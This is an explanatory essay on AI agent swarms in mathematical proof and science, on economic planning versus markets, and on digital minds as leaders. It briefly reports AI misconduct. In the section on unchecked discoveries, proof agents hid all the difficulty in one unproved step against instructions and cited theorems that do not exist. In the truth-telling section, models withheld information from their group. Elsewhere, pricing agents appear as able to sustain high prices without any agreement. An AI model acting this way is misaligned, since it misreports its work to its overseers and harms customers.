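Most of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how an agent uses it. The agent begins with a statement followed by the word "sorry", a placeholder for the missing proof. It replaces the placeholder with small logical steps, and Lean reports any step that doesn't follow and anything left to prove. When no placeholder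 or error remains, the statement is proved. A developer can therefore run thousands of attempts and let a computer pick out the one that works.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a proving system on a public collection of conjectures. The system soon disproved the collection's Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which is a known theorem, because that version lacked one of the theorem's conditions.

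### Five runs compared

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the figures below for the two fluid problems. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives those for the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic has also described how Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* gives the time for the Riemann hypothesis.

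| Result | Agents | Time | Output tokens | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids with friction (Navier–Stokes) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion | Assigned versions of the problem and passed ideas between groups |
| Fluids without friction (Euler) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not reported | Set it as an easier problem |
| Zeros of the zeta function | About 60 | A day and a half, after a failed first session | 31 million over both sessions | Mostly gave encouragement |
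| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Dozens | 11 days | Not reported | Had already proved the theorem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not reported | Six weeks | Not reported | A specialist steered the approach |

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that it can't and others to prove that it can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. The group that found the answer, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, had received some of these shared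 ideas.

The owner made sure that some agents worked on each version of the problem, which is close to what people who favor many copies under one direction recommend.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages, which is few for a group of 10,000. If all 130 billion output tokens came from these agents, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent one message for every 48,000. The group contains almost 50 million pairs of agents, so at least 94% of pairs never exchanged a message, unless agents often wrote to many others at once. In the matched-budget experiments, messages took up much of an entire team's 4,800 tokens. They seem to have been a much smaller burden here, although output tokens don't include the computation used to read them.

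Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 31 million tokens in Anthropic's zeta run would cost about $1,550. The Navier–Stokes result is far more important, so the difference in cost doesn't show that small groups are more efficient.

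The agents also started from an unfashionable idea developed by two mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine, most mathematicians working on the problem relied on computer simulations, but Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, combined an infinite series of smooth solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method required an outside force on the fluid that was too irregular to meet the prize's terms, so the remaining task was to make that force smooth. A large group of copies completed the proof, but their strategy came from human mathematicians having tried different approaches.

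OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so it had reason to think a solution was within reach. The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had worked on related fluid problems for almost a year with help from several AI models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution for fluids without friction used a totally different method from theirs, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI says its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released. It can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

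### Sixty copies and one steersman

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and in August Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which explored the problem in much more depth.

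According to Anthropic, two subagents developed the key mathematical ideas and 13 contributed ideas to them. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. A document Anthropic released about the run lists many approaches that failed, along with a correct side result that the proof didn't use.

If the subagents all ran on the same model, the two that succeeded had no more ability than the 30 that found nothing. The difference must have come from the direction each one took, the ideas it received, or chance. Luck creates a similar problem for studies of eminent scientists, where it can look like exceptional ability. If chance determined which two of the 45 agents looking for ideas succeeded, a run with only ten of those agents would have included at least one of the two about 40% of the time.

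The Fermat run wasted much less work. Claude proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, or 97%, in the final proof. Mathematicians already knew how the proof would go, so Claude's job was to fill in every step in Lean. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform that helped divide the work. The platform kept one shared tree of statements and tracked which ones depended on which, so agents could prove different statements at the same time. A large group suits this kind of work well because each agent can rely on another's theorem without understanding its proof.

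No specialist directed the 60 subagents in August. But when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, it worked with Alpöge, a number theorist who had planned to attack the problem since he was a student. Alpöge writes in a note, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), that he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the decisive step. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

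The later effort lasted six weeks instead of a few days and may have used a better model, so it doesn't show that one expert achieved what 60 agents could not. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not specify the version of Claude. Press reports don't give the number of agents either, so the proof isn't evidence for or against large groups.

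On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof that took a completely different approach, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. If his proof holds up, the hypothesis is another case of independent discovery, and AI mainly affected how soon someone proved it.

### The arithmetic of parallel search

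Suppose that many copies attack a problem independently, each has the same small chance of solving it, and Lean recognises a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

| Chance for each copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 9.5% | 99.995% | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| One in a thousand, with a 30% risk of a shared blind spot | 6.7% | 70% | 70% |

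When each copy's chance of success is small, the chance that at least one succeeds depends almost entirely on that small chance multiplied by the number of copies. Ten thousand copies with a one in a million chance each do as well as 100 copies with a one in 10,000 chance each. More copies can therefore make up for lower ability, but small gains in accuracy compound over a long proof. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 60% would lift the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds from about 1% to 31%.

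The bottom row of the table adds a 30% risk that the problem needs something no copy of the model can supply. Ten thousand copies then succeed 70% of the time, and a million do no better. Adding a second model with the same risk but unrelated blind spots would raise the maximum success rate to 91%. If the second model shared the first one's blind spot 60% of the time, the maximum would be 82%.

This arithmetic also means that failures can be hard to interpret. If each of Claude's first 650 ideas had a one in a thousand chance of working, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 52% chance that all of them failed. A developer who gave up then would have learned very little about whether the model could solve the problem.

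### Simple agents and stronger models

AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing so far to a test of independent search on open problems. In its basic version, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro each work alone with Lean. In its full version, ten copies share a collection of partial proofs, a cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look, and the copies can call on a specialised prover. The full version solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each solution cost a few hundred dollars.

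Tsoukalas and colleagues then made 100 separate attempts at each of those nine problems with the basic version, and it solved all nine. The full version cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic one on two of the problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. Sharing partial proofs therefore seems to save money when a problem is hard enough. Extra attempts by the basic version brought diminishing gains, as expected from the arithmetic. But the comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic version would have solved any of the other 344.

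The choice of model mattered more than the team built around it. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller Gemini models into the basic version, it solved none of the nine problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested newer models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate team built around an older model, had proved 44 of these, or 9%. At a similar cost, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

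A developer also has to choose between making more attempts and making each attempt longer. Moalla and colleagues compared the two on five Erdős problems, using the same model that AlphaProof Nexus used. One long attempt with their system succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $138 including failures. Matching that rate with three shorter attempts cost $202. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one. An agent that continues can learn from its mistakes, but it can get stuck on a bad approach that a fresh copy would avoid.

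All these systems failed on many of the problems they tried. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, for example, solved only 2.5% of its Erdős problems. Such failures matter when a company announces only its successes. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Solving hundreds of different problems is a good use of many agents, because agents working on unrelated problems don't need to coordinate. But the total is weak evidence of ability unless we also know how many problems OpenAI tried.

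### Separate agents that share their work

OpenAI's and Anthropic's groups each worked for one owner. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe their website, EinsteinArena, which is open to anyone's agent. It publishes mathematical problems along with programs that score proposed solutions. Agents can submit an answer, download the best one so far and discuss it with other agents. By May 2026, agents had set new records on 11 of the 15 problems.

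One problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. This number, called the kissing number, is 12 in ordinary space but unknown in 11 dimensions, where the best known arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 balls. Agents on the site tried to fit 594. An agent named CHRONOS made small improvements to early attempts, then another agent found a better kind of arrangement, which several agents refined. A third agent then found a much better arrangement. An agent named KawaiiCorgi found a more efficient way to reduce the remaining overlaps, noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were almost whole, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

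This is good evidence that agents with different owners can build on one another's work. However, the open collaboration added only one ball. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result, and these agents added ten more, bringing the record to 604. They reached 600 fairly easily with the same rounding method but needed a new construction for the last four. So most of the increase came after the researchers took charge, although it depended on what the separate agents had found.

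Bianchi and colleagues did not give a single agent the same total computing, so we don't know whether it would have found the same arrangement. The site also doesn't require people to disclose that they run an agent, so it's hard to tell how much people helped. Many of the other records are tiny improvements. For instance, the best score for fitting 21 circles into a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255.

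### What else changed between the runs

None of the large runs varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. OpenAI used a model it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it during the work with a version that had further training. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also had the solution for fluids without friction, which the earlier agents had to find for themselves. Any of these changes might have mattered as much as having 10,000 agents instead of 100.

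The best test would be to repeat the run with the same model and the same total tokens, divided among 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. At OpenAI's average rate of about 150,000 tokens an hour for each agent, 100 agents would need about a year to produce 130 billion tokens, while 10,000 would need less than four days. Even if both groups found the same proof, the larger group's speed would be an advantage when rivals are working on the same problem.

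### Discoveries that a computer can't check

Large groups are especially useful in mathematics because Lean rejects almost every wrong answer. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined some of AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts and found that the agents often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step, even when instructed not to. Some attempts relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. Lean caught these gaps, but a similar gap in an argument about a disease or an ancient climate could be much harder to notice.

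Suppose that 10,000 agents each propose an explanation for an experimental result, and one in a thousand is right. A perfect check would pass only the ten right explanations. A check that also passes 1% of the wrong ones would let through about 100 more, so only about 9% of the explanations that passed would be right. Using ten times as many agents would multiply both the right and wrong answers by ten, leaving the proportion at 9%. If one in a hundred agents were right instead, the proportion would rise to about half. When checking is imperfect, better agents can therefore make the answers that pass more trustworthy, which adding more agents of the same ability can't do.

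Even in mathematics, scoring programs other than Lean can have faults. Bianchi and colleagues had to keep revising theirs to reject invalid solutions, and eventually calculated the kissing-number scores to 80 digits.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on something closer to experimental science. Specialists helped set its 26 tasks in fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and fusion energy. Each agent received a puzzling observation and a simulator, and had four hours to run experiments and explain the observation. A computer measured how well the explanation predicted new data. Two AI judges then decided which scientific insights it supported, from a list of 306 that the specialists had approved. Any explanation that broke a basic assumption of its field received a combined score of zero.

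| | Predictions | Insights | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 63.7% |

The agents' predictions were almost as good as those based on the scientists' explanations, but the agents' explanations supported far fewer insights. The comparison favours the scientists because their scores represent the progress people had already made on each problem, not what one person could do in four hours, and because some of the insights came from the same published research. But the specialists thought the AI judges were sometimes too generous to the agents.

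The specialists also described how the agents went wrong. On a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that an effect might come from the simulator's settings, but didn't run the simple experiment that would have tested this. GPT-6 Astra recorded how the plasma responded to changes and then stopped exploring. A second agent told to look for untested assumptions might have caught Claude's mistake, while more copies of Claude with the same instructions could easily have repeated it.

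When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the list of insight questions in advance, the insight part of its score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 on the fusion problem. This suggests that the agent could do more than it attempted, partly because it didn't know which questions were worth asking. Alpöge may have given Claude similar help by steering it towards the right setting, but in a new field nobody would have such a list to give.

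EurekaBench tested agents one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a large group would do better. It also used simulators, which let an agent run many experiments in an afternoon. Real experiments on an ice shelf or a fusion reactor take much longer, so a large group of agents would soon run into the shortage of instrument time that DeBardeleben describes.

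## Central direction, markets and local knowledge

An economy is the largest system that people coordinate, and no program can check an economic decision the way Lean checks a proof. A manufacturer that uses its steel to make bicycles may not learn for months whether anyone wanted them. Economists have argued for a century about whether one central authority could make such decisions better than many people trading with one another. AI reopens the argument because a very capable system could do the planning, or agents with separate owners could do the trading.

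### The socialist calculation debate

Mises (1920) made the best-known early argument against planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He accepted that people in a socialist state would still swap their rations, so a cigar would have a price in cigarettes. But the state would own every factory and machine, so nobody would buy or sell them. A steel bridge takes more steel and less cement than a concrete one, and without prices for steel and cement, a planner can't tell which bridge costs the country more.

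In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for each input, raise it if the input ran short and lower it if stocks piled up. Suppose that at a price of *p* bakeries want 120 − 2*p* sacks of flour and mills offer *p* sacks. At a price of 20, bakeries want 80 sacks and mills offer 20. If the board raises the price by a quarter of the shortage each time, the price rises to 35, then 38.75, and eventually settles at 40, where both sides want to trade 40 sacks.

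In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could solve all the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old and slow computing device that might never reach the answer. The price in the flour example would also fail to settle if the board changed it by the whole shortage or surplus instead of a quarter of it. A price of 38 would lead to 44, then 32, 56 and 8, with each swing larger than the last. If these swings happened only in a computer's calculation, they would not bankrupt anyone. But Lange conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he left those to the market.

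In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that central planning is difficult mainly because no single mind ever has all the facts it requires, not because the calculations are hard. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day, and official statistics leave them out by lumping together goods that differ in place or quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

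That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A planner has to compute a plan, collect the facts that go into it and give people a reason to report those facts honestly. More computing power helps most with the first task.

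### Computing a plan

The most careful estimate of the computing required comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. He considers linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable mix of goods that an economy can make from limited resources. It assumes that every good uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so the ten-thousandth towel takes as much cotton as the first. With *n* quantities to choose and *m* limits on resources, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of was a number of steps proportional to

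(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*^2 × log(1/*ε*)

where *ε* is the error that the planner will accept. If the limits increase in step with the quantities, the cost grows as *n*^3.5, and a plan a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes. Shalizi assumes it takes one second, which favors the planner. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, which makes the problem much larger.

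| Size of the plan | Computing time |
|---|---|
| 12 million products | 1 second (assumed) |
| The same products in 1,000 places | About 1,000 years |
| The same products in a million places, or 1,000 places at 1,000 different times | About 30 trillion years |

Faster computers and better methods can greatly shorten these times. According to the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Another improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's 1,000 years to about 12 minutes, although the largest plan in the table would still take more than 700,000 years. The exponent matters even more. If computing time grew as *n*^2.5, the 1,000-year plan would take one year. Computer scientists have found methods with better guarantees since 2012, so Shalizi's figures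 are no longer a firm limit.

Accepting a rougher plan saves little computing time. The time depends on the error only through its logarithm, so allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. Computing just the right prices and letting firms do the rest would not help either, because finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan.

Dividing the problem saves far more time. If each of the 1,000 places planned for itself, each plan would take one second and a single computer could finish them all in 17 minutes. But the places compete for the same workers and materials, so their plans would clash. They could adjust by trading with one another, and each would then behave much like a firm in a market. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that trade between pairs of agents can get close to a workable set of prices in time that grows only as *n*^2. An economy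 a thousand times as large would then take a million times as long, instead of 30 billion times. But the prices depend on who trades first, and may not be the ones a planner would choose.

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, Shalizi considers the computer scientist Paul Cockshott's claim that planning needs far less computing than this. Cockshott's method adds up the resources that a given list of goods requires. It is fast because somebody has already made the hard decisions about what to make and how to make each thing.

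Real production is also harder to plan than linear programming assumes. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. No general method can quickly find the best plan when many goods have fixed costs like this. Markets don't handle such goods perfectly either, and often produce monopolies.

A plan also needs a goal. Someone has to decide how much each good is worth relative to the others, such as how many nappies a towel is worth. A company can choose whatever earns the most money, but a planner for the whole economy can't use that test, because it sets the prices that determine what earns money. An AI system could ask everyone what they want, which no Soviet planner could do, but people would still disagree. If they voted on a short summary of the plan, the planner would still have to fill in millions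 of details, which also involve choices about what matters.

Shalizi still accepts that planning works on a smaller scale, when the planner has good data, a clear goal and a limited problem. He also accepts that planners will be able to handle larger problems as computing power grows.

### Collecting local knowledge

Hayek's argument depends on local knowledge staying local. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will weaken that condition. Software can now learn from sales records, transcripts and cameras much of what a good shopkeeper or technician knows but has never written down. AI can also let a head office consider far more of this information at once.

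They describe a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. The headquarters can keep track of *K* cafés. When it directs a café together with the others, the manager's extra effort produces *λ* times as much as it otherwise would. The share of that effort's value that the manager could get without the headquarters is *α*. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever

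*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only ten needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12. The figure falls to 2.4 if it can follow 50, and to 1.2 if it can follow all 100. These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of better computers, because in the model a café that the headquarters owns but can't follow gains nothing from working with it, whereas a real chain would let that café's manager run it.

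Some retail chains moved decisions from shops to head office long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers chose what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this rise as consistent with their argument, though large chains may also have grown because they can get better prices from suppliers, which has nothing to do with local knowledge.

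Knowledge can also move from the centre to local units. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a café chain's head office also has plenty of unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the local manager may be following a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the skills of a head office. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation challenge as teams without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect central control to win where one unit's decisions strongly affect another's.

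They also mention experiments in which one strong agent did better than a team. These experiments are weak evidence about economies, because an agent working alone on a task can usually see everything the team can see. Hayek's problem arises because no one can see all the information spread across an economy.

A more serious difficulty is that AI also makes the economy more complicated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Machines that act in the economy create new situations that other machines have to plan for. Agents might trade more often, start more businesses and order more custom products. Planning ten times as many quantities would take about 3,200 times as much computing under Shalizi's formula, so a planner whose computers had become a thousand times as fast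 would have fallen behind.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect central control to increase anyway if communication keeps getting faster and models keep improving. They allow for exceptions when a decision can't wait, as when a rover on Mars meets an obstacle, and when the relevant facts are rare and poorly recorded. They also think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. Hayek would have considered that a large exception, since he thought economic problems arise only because things change.

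### Reasons to tell the truth

A planner who can collect and process every report still can't be sure the reports are true. Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors and its manager earns a bonus for meeting the planner's target. If the manager reports that the factory can make only 80, the planner will set a target that is easy to meet. Such lies don't cancel out the way random errors tend to, because every manager has the same reason to understate capacity. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for them.

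Rules meant to control managers can reward waste. The economist Yuri Maltsev, in a foreword to a work by Mises, recalls that Soviet planners set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10%, a firm that spent 100 roubles to make something earned a profit of 10 roubles, and it could earn 20 by wasting another 100 on the same thing.

AI could catch some of this. A camera can count tractors, and a model with data from a thousand factories could probably recognise an unlikely report. In Patel's automated firm, every manager would be a copy with the same aims and no bonus to protect. But several of the capable models described earlier withheld information from their own group even though they gained nothing by it. Customers, workers and suppliers would also still be people with their own interests. For example, a customer who would pay $50 for shoes has good reason to tell the seller's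 AI that $30 is the limit.

People also need a reason to acquire knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who owns the ovens benefits from learning what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge would still earn money if the manager left the chain. Once headquarters owns the ovens and can copy the knowledge, the manager has less reason to learn.

Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a related argument by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. When people study a problem of their own, they also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If agents solve the problem for them, they learn less and this shared knowledge shrinks, in the extreme case until it disappears. This would hurt a market of personal agents just as much as a central planner that learns from people.

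### Why firms stop growing

Capitalist economies already contain much central direction. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explains why. A buyer in a market has to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract, and economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs. An employer can replace a long series of contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But a firm becomes harder to manage as it grows, and its managers make more mistakes. The firm should therefore expand until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

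Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by making distant work easier to manage. He added in a note that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. An invented example shows how much the size of a firm depends on these two costs. Suppose each market transaction costs $10, and each transaction a firm handles itself costs one cent more than the one before.

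| Cost of a market transaction | Increase in internal cost per transaction | Transactions the firm handles itself |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 cent | 1,000 |
| $5 | Half a cent | 1,000 |
| $1 | Half a cent | 200 |
| $5 | A tenth of a cent | 5,000 |

If AI halves both the cost of using markets and the growth in management costs, the firm stays the same size. If it reduces the cost of using markets by 90% and only halves the growth in management costs, the firm shrinks by four-fifths. If it halves the cost of using markets and reduces the growth in management costs by 90%, the firm becomes five times as large. Patel expects copies to communicate almost without cost inside a firm, which corresponds to the bottom row. The row above it corresponds to the view that agents will search and bargain cheaply for everyone. Both changes may well happen, and we can't predict from any theory which will be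 larger.

Coase held that firms differ from a planned economy because they arise voluntarily. A firm that takes on too much loses business to the market or to other firms. A planner for the whole economy has no such rivals, so no loss of business would show that it has grown too large.

### Agents that trade for people

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for the market side. It imagines agents that shop, negotiate and apply for jobs on a person's behalf. An agent can compare thousands of offers and has no reason to hurry. In January 2026, for example, it could have started bargaining with many owners at once over a holiday home for the summer of 2027. Such agents would make it harder for firms to profit from customers' confusion, as phone companies do when customers choose the wrong contract.

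Agents could also make better use of central matching, which combines one central calculation with facts that only individuals know. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants apply to the employer they like best. Each employer provisionally keeps its favourite applicants and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer can drop someone it was keeping if it prefers a new applicant. The process ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

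At that point no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Applicants also can't gain by lying about their preferences, which solves the problem of honest reporting on at least one side. The computing is easy, since 1,000 applicants and 1,000 employers can produce at most a million applications. The obstacle has been that hardly anyone can rank 1,000 employers, but an agent that knew its user well could.

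Deferred acceptance works because it covers a narrow problem with a clear standard of success, the kind of problem for which Shalizi thinks planning is possible. It doesn't determine how many jobs there should be or what anyone should produce.

Early evidence on such agents is mixed. Shahidi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which job seekers did better when an AI system interviewed them, and another in which algorithmic help with written applications increased hiring. But when applications take little effort, employers can receive too many. If 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each applies for five, employers read an average of 50 applications each. If everyone's agent applies for all 100 jobs, each employer receives 1,000 applications and still has only one job to fill. Anyone who goes back to five applications while the others send 100 is less likely to be hired.

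A small fee for each application would help by making people pay for some of the trouble they cause. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, has introduced a similar fee that website owners can charge AI agents for each page the agents collect.

Agents may not make prices much fairer. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Sellers can respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. A platform that provides its customers' agent can also steer those customers towards its own products.

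Sellers' agents could keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $1,000 a day at a high price, and either could win all the other's customers by charging slightly less. If the rival takes a month to respond, the shop that cuts its price earns almost $30,000 extra. If the rival's agent matches the cut within a minute, the shop gains only about 70 cents before both are left with lower prices, so neither has a reason to cut. Shahidi and colleagues mention that pricing agents could cause problems like those economists have studied in earlier pricing algorithms. They regard the overall effect of agents on people's welfare as an open question that only evidence can settle.

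Even a market that works smoothly responds only to people who have money. Shalizi points out that people can starve in a market economy because richer customers will pay more for the food. More capable shopping agents wouldn't change that, and might make it worse if the best agents were expensive.

### How each arrangement fails

Suppose a planner forecasts how much flour each of 1,000 towns of equal size will need, and each forecast is typically wrong by 5%. If the errors are independent, the national total will be wrong by only about 0.16%, and towns with too much flour can supply those with too little. If all the forecasts share one mistake, every town may be 5% short at once, so none can supply the others. The same could happen without a planner if the bakers in every town used copies of one model to forecast demand.

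Many independent agents can also fail when each one does what its owner wants. Imagine a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where whatever remains after each season doubles before the next, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents with different owners can each take 10 tonnes a season indefinitely. If one agent takes 12, its catch rises by 20% at first, but the stock shrinks every year and the lake is empty in the fifth season. If all five take 12, it is empty in the third. Each agent may foresee this and still have no reason to hold back, because the others would catch the fish it left behind.

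One owner directing all five agents would stop at 50 tonnes, but that sustains the stock only if the owner is right about how fast the fish multiply. Suppose the owner controls 100 such lakes and believes that the fish double each year, when they increase by 80%. Taking 50 tonnes a season would empty every lake in the fourth season, unless someone reported the falling stocks and the owner believed the report. If 100 people each owned one lake and made their own estimates, some would empty theirs, and the others could learn from those mistakes.

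The two failures need different remedies. A planner that discovers its mistake can correct it everywhere at once, so it mainly needs honest reports and people who are free to contradict it. The five agents on one lake already know what is wrong and need a rule that binds them all. A limit of ten tonnes each would be enough. The enforcer would need to know how many fish were in the lake and how many each agent caught, but the agents could still decide where to sell their catch and at what price.

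## What leading a large organisation requires of a digital mind

A catch limit can stop five fishing agents from emptying a lake, but a company or government department also needs someone to decide what it should do. Its leader sets aims, allocates money and people, handles cases nobody else can, gathers information, motivates staff and answers for the results. A digital mind might do some of these tasks far better than any person but barely be able to do others.

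### The work of a leader

Setting aims depends less on intelligence than the other tasks do. Like Shalizi's planner, a digital leader would need somebody to decide, for instance, how much a cancer hospital is worth relative to 50 village clinics. It could show voters or owners what each choice would lead to. It might also pursue the chosen aim more consistently than a person who has a career to consider, which is a disadvantage if the owners stated the aim badly.

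Allocating resources suits a digital mind much better. A chief executive who receives 2,000 spending proposals a year and works 2,500 hours can spend at most an hour and a quarter on each, even by doing nothing else. A digital mind could study every proposal in depth and compare it with all the others, but it would still depend on forecasts from division heads who want the money.

When a supplier collapses or a product injures someone, the problem often goes to the organisation's leader because it affects several departments. Copies of a digital leader could work on a hundred such problems at once, so none would have to wait. They would probably do worse when an event was unlike anything in their training, and they might not notice that it was unfamiliar.

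A digital leader could read every contract, complaint and maintenance log in the company, whereas a human leader sees mostly summaries. But some of the local knowledge that Hayek described is never written down. People may also tell a colleague over lunch things they wouldn't tell a system that stores everything.

People need encouragement from their leaders, unlike software agents. A digital leader could talk to each of 100,000 employees every week, which no human leader could, but part of the effect of a leader's attention comes from its scarcity. When a human boss stays until midnight to help finish a job, the staff can see that the job matters because the boss has given up an evening, whereas a digital mind gives up nothing comparable.

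Answering for results is probably the hardest of these tasks to hand over to a digital mind. It can keep a complete record of its decisions and explain them at any length. But nobody can fine or imprison it, and its owner can replace it overnight with a version that did not make the same promises.

### What gets lost between layers

No one can supervise 100,000 people directly, so large organisations put layers of managers between the leader and the front line. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the leader loses some control at each layer. If 90% of what a leader intends survives each of five layers, only 0.9^5, or 59%, reaches the people who do the work. Reports lose accuracy in the same way as they pass up to the leader.

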